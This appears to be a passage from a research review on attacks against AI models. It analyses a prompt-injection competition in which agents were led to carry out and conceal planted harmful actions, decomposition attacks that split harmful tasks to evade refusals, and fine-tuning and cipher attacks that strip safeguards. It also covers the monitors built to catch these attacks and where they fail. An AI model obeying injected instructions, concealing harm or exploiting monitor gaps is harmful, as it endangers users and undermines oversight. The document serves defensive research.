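Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program. In those last seven, nothing checked whether the reply concealed the attack. Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), therefore slightly overstates the criteria when it says that an attack counted only if the agent hid it.

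Participants made 271,588 attempts. After seeing the agent's response to each one, they could submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and the judges accepted 8,648. The published overall attack success rate of 3.2% is the number of accepted attacks divided by all attempts. It would be 13% if only submitted attacks were counted.

The organisers removed exact duplicates, but they counted a second success if a participant changed one word of a working attack and tried it again. The total of 8,648 is therefore a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses the participants found. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks can hide repeats of the same one, and that training agents on more attacks has even made them easier to hijack.

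### Results by model

Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison covers 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four from a pilot round.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of harmful acts that also passed the second judge | 24% | 53% |
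| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of selected attacks in later reruns | 2.5% | 45% |

The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is much less reassuring than the success rate per attempt. With thousands of tries, participants successfully attacked the most resistant model in about a third of the scenarios.

The requirement to hide the harm also lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives its published rate of 8.5%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 implies that it carried out the harmful act in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The higher figure is more relevant to irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, because discovering the harm afterwards would not restore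 the data.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using specialised tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The organisers had based the coding scenarios on transcripts from real coding tools, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models resisted these attacks better because the scenarios resembled their safety training. If they are right, less realistic scenarios may exaggerate the danger. But coding differs from shopping in many other ways, and the competition did not test this explanation separately. Results also varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts during computer use, and Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse there than with specialised tools.

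Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate per attempt for every model. Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more breaks, with no sign of a plateau. Participants were therefore not running out of attacks that worked, but they may not have kept discovering new weaknesses, because slightly altered copies of an old attack also add to the total. For several models, the success rate rose after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

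More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the result was not statistically significant. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. The data are consistent with a fairly strong link between capability and resistance, no link, or a weak tendency for more capable models to resist less.

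Who developed a model seemed to matter more than how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Differences in training could plausibly explain these results, but the competition could not isolate their effect.

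Gray Swan sells security testing. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and several other developers of the tested models also helped to design it. To limit bias, the organisers gave each participant a different set of random names for the models. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, and how often attacks on a model succeeded showed no clear relation to how many people had attacked it.

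### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them on the original 13 models and two more. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and did so only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

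Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on well-defended models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. Dziemian makes the stronger claim that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can likely crack everything.

The evidence for that is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only 44 of the selected attacks were ones that had worked on Opus, and they came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had broken it. Those scenarios may have been easier to attack on any model, which would make the attacks look unusually transferable. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some attacks may have suited several models from the start. A fairer comparison would use attacks on strong and weak models from the same scenarios.

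There is better evidence that some attacks need little adaptation. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 versions of it. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%. Blocking the most successful strategy would therefore leave many others that work almost as well. The researchers recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from decisions, as CaMeL does.

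The reruns also show why 0.5% is a poor estimate of the danger from an attack already known to work. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models the attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. The competition's rate mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack. A criminal who has found one can reuse it, and it could then succeed far more often than the average for all the attempts that led to it. But the reruns used exactly the same conversation each time, so the criminal would still need victims whose agents were doing something similar.

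### How far the rates apply outside the competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants had information that most real attackers would have to find out or guess. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, including which tools the agent had already used. They also knew which action the agent had to take, down to details such as the identifier of a particular email. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks because the exchange ended with the agent's response. An attacker who can reply to the agent, or plant several pieces of text for it to find one after another, might succeed more often.

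The organisers also asked developers to switch off any classifiers and filters they normally run around their models. The competition therefore tested how well developers had trained the models to resist attacks, and a finished product with its filters on should let fewer attacks through.

Even so, the competition's success rates are not a strict upper bound. They average over people with very different skills, so a determined expert could do better. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results also depend heavily on the habits of a few people. Many successful hijackings were not counted because they failed to hide the harm, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show. Seeing the conversation may also have helped attackers less than expected. In the AgentDojo experiments, knowing the names of the user and the model raised success against GPT-4o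 only from 45.8% to 47.7%, though guessing either name wrongly cut it to about 23%. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they were not designed for.

An informal challenge gives some idea of what happens when attackers know less. Willison (2026) wrote in June that about 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts by email to get an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to leak information. None succeeded, though a more skilled attacker might have. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 should have worked, and zero successes would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.05%. However, the agent ran on a newer model and faced a different task, so the attackers' lack of information may not fully explain the difference. Willison credits the developers' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do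 irreversible damage.

Most models in the Arena ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The organisers switched it off to be fair to models that lack it, but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. This inconsistency makes the ranking harder to interpret. Many people also now use agents with reasoning on. In the reruns, the selected attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

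One model is too few to generalise from, because reasoning can make some models more vulnerable to attack and others less. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on 224 harmful prompts in Korean, which tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 21.8 percentage points for A.X K2, lowered it by 25.5 points for GLM-5.1, and made almost no difference for Qwen3.5. The Arena's rates for models without reasoning could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for the same models with reasoning.

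Each attack also had only one judged trial per model, although the reruns showed that the same text can work once and fail the next time. Much of this randomness averages out over thousands of attempts, but it matters more for results based on few successes, such as those for Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is dangerous because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate is per attack, and most emails and web pages contain no attack. If an agent read 10,000 emails and ten contained attacks of average quality, the expected number of successes would be 0.05, or five if all ten contained an attack that already worked half the time. We can infer little from the competition about which case is closer to normal use, since it did not measure how many attacks are in circulation or how good they are.

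### Later rounds

The published Arena results describe models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Selected attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the reruns, compared with 45% against its predecessor. Developers now run the benchmark built from the competition on their newer models before release.

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, April, June, July and August. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published a comparable analysis of the later rounds.

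In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that all models on the public platform now run with their guardrails on. The contest's results should therefore be closer to what a customer would experience, but harder to compare with those of the earlier competition.

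Finding good attackers is also becoming harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If success rates fall in future rounds, a shortage of skilled attackers may be part of the reason.

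## Experiments on splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests

An experiment on decomposition attacks has to show that each part of the task looks harmless alone, that the parts together achieve the harmful goal, and that the attacker couldn't have achieved it without the strong model. A prompt injection test only has to show whether the agent carried out the planted instruction.

Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help with a surprise party but doesn't want to reveal the party to it. In separate conversations, they ask for restaurants with a private room, a menu without nuts and a toast in Finnish. None of these requests mentions a party, but together the answers are enough to hold one. Most people can find a restaurant and a menu unaided, so the chatbot may have contributed only the toast. Counting the whole party as the chatbot's work in an experiment would overstate its help.

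### What the strong model adds

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, described how an attacker might give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model with working safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without safeguards. In their experiments, pairs of models used this way produced hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, objected that strong models would do the example tasks when asked directly, so an attacker didn't need to split them.

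They measure the strong model's contribution as uplift:

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. Ignoring r_weak can badly distort the result. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, most of the models tested scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. If a weak model scores 80% alone and a decomposition attack scores 85%, the strong model has added only five percentage points.

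Uplift also depends on which model the attacker already has. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had a supervising model split ten hard cybersecurity exercises and pass the parts to GPT-5.2 disguised as ordinary engineering work. With the open-weight gpt-oss-120b supervising, the share solved rose from zero to 36.7%. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% with or without the help. Ten exercises are too few for precise rates. A benchmark that meets the third condition today may stop meeting it when someone releases a better open-weight model.

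### Questions that weak models get wrong

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), released in June 2025, around this problem. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to make them more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions, 50 in all, met these criteria.

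In the attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B splits each question, sends the parts to a strong model and uses the replies to choose an answer. On its own, it scores about as well as random guessing. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly when the attacker asks the strong model directly, splits the question, or uses the most successful of four jailbreak methods.

| Strong model | Direct request | Split request | Best jailbreak |
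|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | 86.1% |

Splitting helped most with models that refused the direct question, and hardly at all with o3-mini, which usually answered it. On ordinary questions that models do not refuse, splitting lowered accuracy. The gain therefore seems to come from avoiding refusals, not from giving the model more reasoning steps.

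The parts of the divided questions did not always look harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so someone better at dividing questions might do more damage. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat the questions as a random sample. Choosing the right option also does not show that someone could carry out an attack. A smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

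### Tasks that agents carry out

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which tests models' actions instead of their answers. The researchers wrote 101 outlines of harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each outline is a graph of steps that depend on one another, so no single step completes the task. Software filled in the steps with specific actions, and GPT-4o turned the results into 253 written tasks, which the researchers checked by hand. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

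To check that the subtasks looked harmless, they gave each one on its own to three guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models rated between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless, and human labels agreed with theirs at least 94% of the time in a sample of 150. These figures are for single subtasks, so if 3% of subtasks are flagged and the flags are independent, a task with six subtasks has about a 17% chance of at least one flag.

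Seven agents attempted every task whole and then in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part but kept the agent's changes to files and databases. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks, but when the tasks were split, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. The share of tasks these six fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused far fewer whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%. When a split attack failed, the usual cause was a mistake by the agent, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any agent's failures.

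As a check on the third condition, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, which completed none of them despite never refusing. An attacker with only a model this weak could not complete the tasks with it, but many attackers now have better models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was among the six agents that completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks. An attacker could run it on rented hardware with no model provider monitoring the requests. For that attacker, using the best closed-weight model would raise the completion rate by at most about 26 percentage points.

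### Whether better models make the attack more useful

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, studied how the quality of the answers affects the attack. They collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 subject areas. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its refusals removed turned each aim into five neutral questions. Eight other models answered the questions in separate sessions, and the same Qwen model combined each set of answers. Four language models then compared pairs of combined answers to the same aim. Each picked the one it judged more helpful to an attacker, and an answer needed at least three votes to win.

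Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families generally supplied more useful material than the smallest ones. Liao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical bound:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kL/2)

R is the probability that a model's combined answers to an attacker's k questions give a forbidden result. R* is the same probability for an ideal model that matches the patterns in its training data perfectly. L is the real model's average excess loss per answer, which measures how much worse it predicts text than the ideal model does. As L falls towards zero, R must approach R*. If the training data contains scattered pieces of a harmful procedure, R* may be high, and R will eventually get close to it as models improve.

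The bound doesn't require R to rise steadily, and it can be too loose to be informative. With five questions and an excess loss of 1 per answer, the right-hand side is 1.58, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. An experiment with everyday instructions gives more direct evidence for the mechanism. Liao and colleagues trained small models on the separate facts behind 100 how-to instructions, but not on the instructions themselves. Wider networks assigned higher probability to the missing instructions.

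The comparison of existing models depends heavily on the judges. When the four judges compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, they all chose the same winner for only 20.5% of the aims. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.066. It was higher for the other pairs of models but never above 0.43.

In a separate test that scored each combined answer from 0 to 1, answers built from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B's responses averaged 0.85, against 0.98 for GPT-5.2. Either the judges were generous or the model that combined the responses contributed much of the content, despite instructions to use only what it received. Liao and colleagues did not test the combining model alone or compare split requests with direct ones, so their results rank the answering models but do not show that an attacker needed any of them.

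Refusals also make the effect of model size harder to judge. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11.1% of the neutral questions outright and did worse in the comparisons than several smaller models. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright but partly refused another 19.2%, and its partial refusals still contained information the attacker could use.

### Why the results differ

In DecompBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems to contradict the trend of larger models completing more. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models overthinking. Liao and colleagues asked for short factual answers, so the models they tested had fewer chances to make a mistake partway through a task.

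The choice of tasks can greatly change the success rate, even for the same model. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on one phishing task and one weapons task, running each task 20 times for each way of delivering the requests. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when a single message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one by one in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh agent. Splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost nothing usable in either task, yet it completed more than 40% of DecompBench's split tasks.

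A stricter definition of success can't explain that gap, because Isak and Dressman required only half the items on their checklist, while DecompBench required all of them. The kinds of task and how the researchers divided them are more likely causes. Isak and Dressman also reached the models through GitHub Copilot, which may have had different safeguards.

GPT-5 also differed between the two benchmarks, leaving about half of the biology parts in BSD unanswered but refusing a part in at most 16.6% of DecompBench tasks. This may be because developers guard biology closely and because a much weaker model wrote BSD's parts.

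Splitting also has less room to help on older sets of agent tasks. On one of these, MT-AgentRisk, the agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused only 20% to 55% of the tasks and completed about 30% without any splitting. DecompBench depends less on judges than the comparison by Liao and colleagues does, because ordinary code alone decided about three quarters of its checks.

Studies also differ on whether splitting a task can make a model more capable. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions they used. But on 12 cybersecurity exercises, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that choosing each part in response to the last result had a success rate of 63.9%, compared with 44.4% when GPT-5.2 was given the whole task and 27.8% for a fixed split. Choosing parts this way may help on exercises that give feedback, but 36 runs on 12 exercises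 are too few to be sure.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

Classifiers that check one request at a time detect these attacks poorly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight safety classifier, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

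The researchers then saved up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the smaller Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers could still cause more false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated transcripts of agents at work, including 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless counterparts. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78.4%, and one that read everything so far caught 95.6%. The 78.4% is surprisingly high for attacks made of harmless-looking parts. Many of these transcripts probably contain an openly harmful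 step, which makes them easier to catch than a well-disguised attack.

A provider also needs to know when to intervene. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but no later than the action that completed the goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks had well-timed flags in only 16.6% of them, and the best monitor in 49.5%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag can still stop an attacker, but honest users may take the same preparatory steps.

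With most of the models tested, monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first sign of harm. The timing results are less certain than the detection rates because language models marked where the harm began, and two of them chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of a sample of 40.

The instructions given to a monitor can matter as much as the amount it reads. A monitor told to judge the intent of all the messages together had an AUC of 0.96 for split tasks but only 0.52 for prompt injection. When Pramod and colleagues told it to judge the agent's actions, its AUC was 0.95 for split tasks and 0.99 for prompt injection. One monitor can therefore cover both attacks in these simulations, though a 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic bans.

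### Linking conversations and accounts

If the attacker starts a new conversation for each part, the provider has to gather the evidence across conversations. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, does this by keeping an inventory for each user. Experts first list what an attack requires. A language model then checks each conversation for those items, and the system adds any it finds to the user's inventory. Repeated or irrelevant conversations add nothing. In the party example, Magnet would record a venue, a menu and a toast, then flag the user once enough of the list was complete.

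Across 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when conversations were judged separately. Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. If half of the cases were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. At those rates, only about 2% of flagged users would be attackers on a service where one user in a thousand was an attacker. Magnet also misses attacks that the experts have not listed, and it assumes that the attacker keeps the same user ID.

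Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find past requests that serve the same hidden aim as a new one, even when the wording and subject differ. The search doesn't need a user ID. A guard model then checks the new request together with the closest matches. With Llama 3.1 8B as the guard, retrieving five past requests instead of one raised the share of harmful requests caught from 49.5% to 76.5%. About 91% of the guard's flags were correct on the test data.

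The search works less well when other users have similar requests. Among 50,000 real user messages, the top result shared the new request's aim 95.7% of the time. Adding similar-looking requests with different aims and parts of other split tasks lowered this to 77.2%. For harmful aims alone, the top result was correct only 51% to 62% of the time across the five retrieval models tested. The retrieval model has only 22 million parameters, but the provider has to store and search people's past conversations, which considerably reduces their privacy.

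Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a faster monitor that also works across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each new request, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. If a cluster becomes suspicious enough, a language model reviews its requests together and either blocks or allows the new one. Most requests never reach that last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

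They hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. In the results below, an attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
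| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Reading conversations across accounts roughly halved the share of harmless conversations blocked when catching 85% of attacks. Even so, a false-block rate of 4.30% means blocking about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a test that also had 272 harmful ones. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

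Six red-teamers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found ways to scatter related requests across clusters, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variations of the same text from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts of a task can still get some of them through.

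### When requests cannot be linked

Magnet can't track an attacker who changes accounts, but clustering and retrieval can still work if the requests are similar or serve a recognisable aim. This is consistent with the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for unlinkable accounts, which is severe when honest new users want the same pieces as the attacker. The harmless traffic in the clustering experiment came mostly from general coding and web tasks, so the attacks may have stood out. Traffic with many requests from honest security researchers would be a harder test.

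Providers can also make new accounts harder to get. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest checking identity or payment, and note that switching between accounts may look unusual. They cite an espionage campaign that used split tasks, where Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. Isak and Dressman propose linking users by payment method, device or network address instead of user ID. Neither team measured how many attacks such limits would prevent or how many honest users would be turned away.

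## Experiments on fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals altogether, after which a plain request may be enough, whereas splitting up a harmful task works around safeguards that remain intact. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers send a model the same harmful requests before and after the extra training and compare how often it complies. They also need to test the model's ability in the subject, because compliance is of little use to an attacker if the model can't give accurate answers.

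An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service has to get past the provider's checks. Those checks don't apply to someone who retrains a downloaded model, so only resistance built into the weights can stop them. Customers with no harmful intent may also remove a model's safeguards accidentally when they fine-tune it.

### What a provider can check

A provider can first screen the customer's training data. When Microsoft's software rejects a file, it lists the types of harm it found, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the job. During training, the provider can mix examples of refusals into the data so that the model is still trained to refuse. The provider can then test the finished model before giving the customer access, and filter its inputs and outputs while it is in use.

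OpenAI tests the finished model for 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. None is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the category for illicit acts would presumably catch some of those answers. OpenAI tells the customer which categories a model failed. An honest customer needs that information to repair the training data, but it would also help an attacker.

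Limiting the amount of training data would not do much to prevent fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples for fine-tuning and recommends starting with 50, and experiments have removed safeguards with sets of about that size.

A more basic weakness of screening examples one by one is that the harm may lie in what the examples teach together. A filter can correctly classify every example in a file as harmless and still let through a set that changes how the model responds to requests the file never mentions. Stricter screening would also block more honest customers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Fine-tuning blocked*, users complain that the service rejected training files they considered clean, and one says it blocked a data set it had accepted a month earlier. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reports that a model trained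 to plan data analysis failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply says OpenAI had since released a fix. False blocks probably occur, but these unverified complaints from a few customers don't show how often.

### Training data in code

A customer can hide harmful training data by writing it in a code. The fine-tuned model learns to answer harmful requests written in that code but still refuses the same requests in plain English. Neither a human reviewer nor an ordinary filter detects anything wrong.

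In August 2025, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced a benchmark for defences against cipher attacks. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some copies learned one of seven codes along with harmful answers, and others learned ordinary tasks such as predicting what a protein does. A defence had to catch harmful requests without obstructing ordinary uses.

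The study compared four monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation filter, which scores text for harmful content. The second was a separate Claude model that the attacker could not train, instructed to look for coded messages. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, given similar instructions for checking its own inputs. The fourth was a probe that reads the model's activations at the last token of the input.

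| Monitor | Coded harmful requests caught, worst to best code | Average over seven codes | Accuracy on models tuned for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0–0.2% | Under 0.1% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate model | 45.8–100% | 89.5% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Tuned model checking itself | 87.4–99.9% | 96.4% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.4% | 99.6–100% |

The moderation filter failed because it checks the surface of the text, where the harm isn't visible. The model, however, has to decode a request to answer it, so its activations contain information about what the request means. The tuned model's good score is less reassuring than it looks because the attacker chooses the model's training data and could train it to approve harmful requests.

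The probe's training data covered four of the seven codes. On the other three, it detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful requests, even though one of those codes belonged to a type absent from the training data. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse. Adding a single type of code to its training data produced most of the improvement, which suggests that a provider would not need to anticipate every code.

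The researchers also tested how widely information about harm was spread across the model's activations. They found the direction in the activations that best separated harmful from harmless requests, removed it, and repeated the search on what was left. Each of the first 100 directions separated the two perfectly on its own. A defence that monitors or adjusts only one direction could therefore miss harm that shows up along others.

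The researchers did not test the probe against attacks designed to fool it. Adaptive attacks greatly raised success rates in the prompt injection experiments, so the 99.4% average is best read as a result against attackers who don't know about the probe. The researchers also did not test a concurrent attack they mention, which works through variations in ordinary, harmless-looking answers. The threat may grow as models improve, since larger models were better at reasoning in code, and the researchers dropped two codes that were more secure only because the model couldn't use them to give harmful answers.

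### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lists three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, and no GPT-5 or GPT-6 models. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. In July, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers can keep using their existing tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

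Some of this business has moved to Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft advertised itself as the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026. It also offers fine-tuning of open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Strict checks on fine-tuning these open-weight models would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download the same model and train it elsewhere.

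The best-documented attacks on fine-tuning services at these two companies now concern models well behind the best ones. This makes the attacks less dangerous, because removing an old model's refusals gives the attacker only that model's abilities. OpenAI has not presented the closure as a safety measure. Customers who want to adapt a newer model now have a reason to turn to open-weight models.

### Open-weight models before and after

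FAR.AI, a research organisation, built a set of tools for measuring what an open-weight model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to ten sizes of model from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families.

They wanted to know how much useful help each model would give with a dangerous task, but a public test of that kind would itself be dangerous. They therefore multiplied two safer measurements:

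E = A × C

A is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. C is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, as judged by a language model. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are removed minus E before.

The table shows the biology results for Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates.

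| Llama 3 model, by parameters | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | E after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy. Meta's safety training had taught the models to withhold what they knew, and they kept that knowledge after fine-tuning removed the refusals. A second method, which edits the weights without any training, was even more effective. It raised compliance to 98% or more in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and barely changed the quality of their answers to trivia questions. Fine-tuning lowered that quality, though by much less in the largest model than in the smallest.

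The gap broadly widens as models grow, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the requests before anyone tampered with it. The Qwen results show even more clearly that the gap depends on a model's initial compliance rate. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released, and fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced that to 51%. Fine-tuning raised the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 21% to 92%. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model's safeguards are durable or that it had hardly any to begin with.

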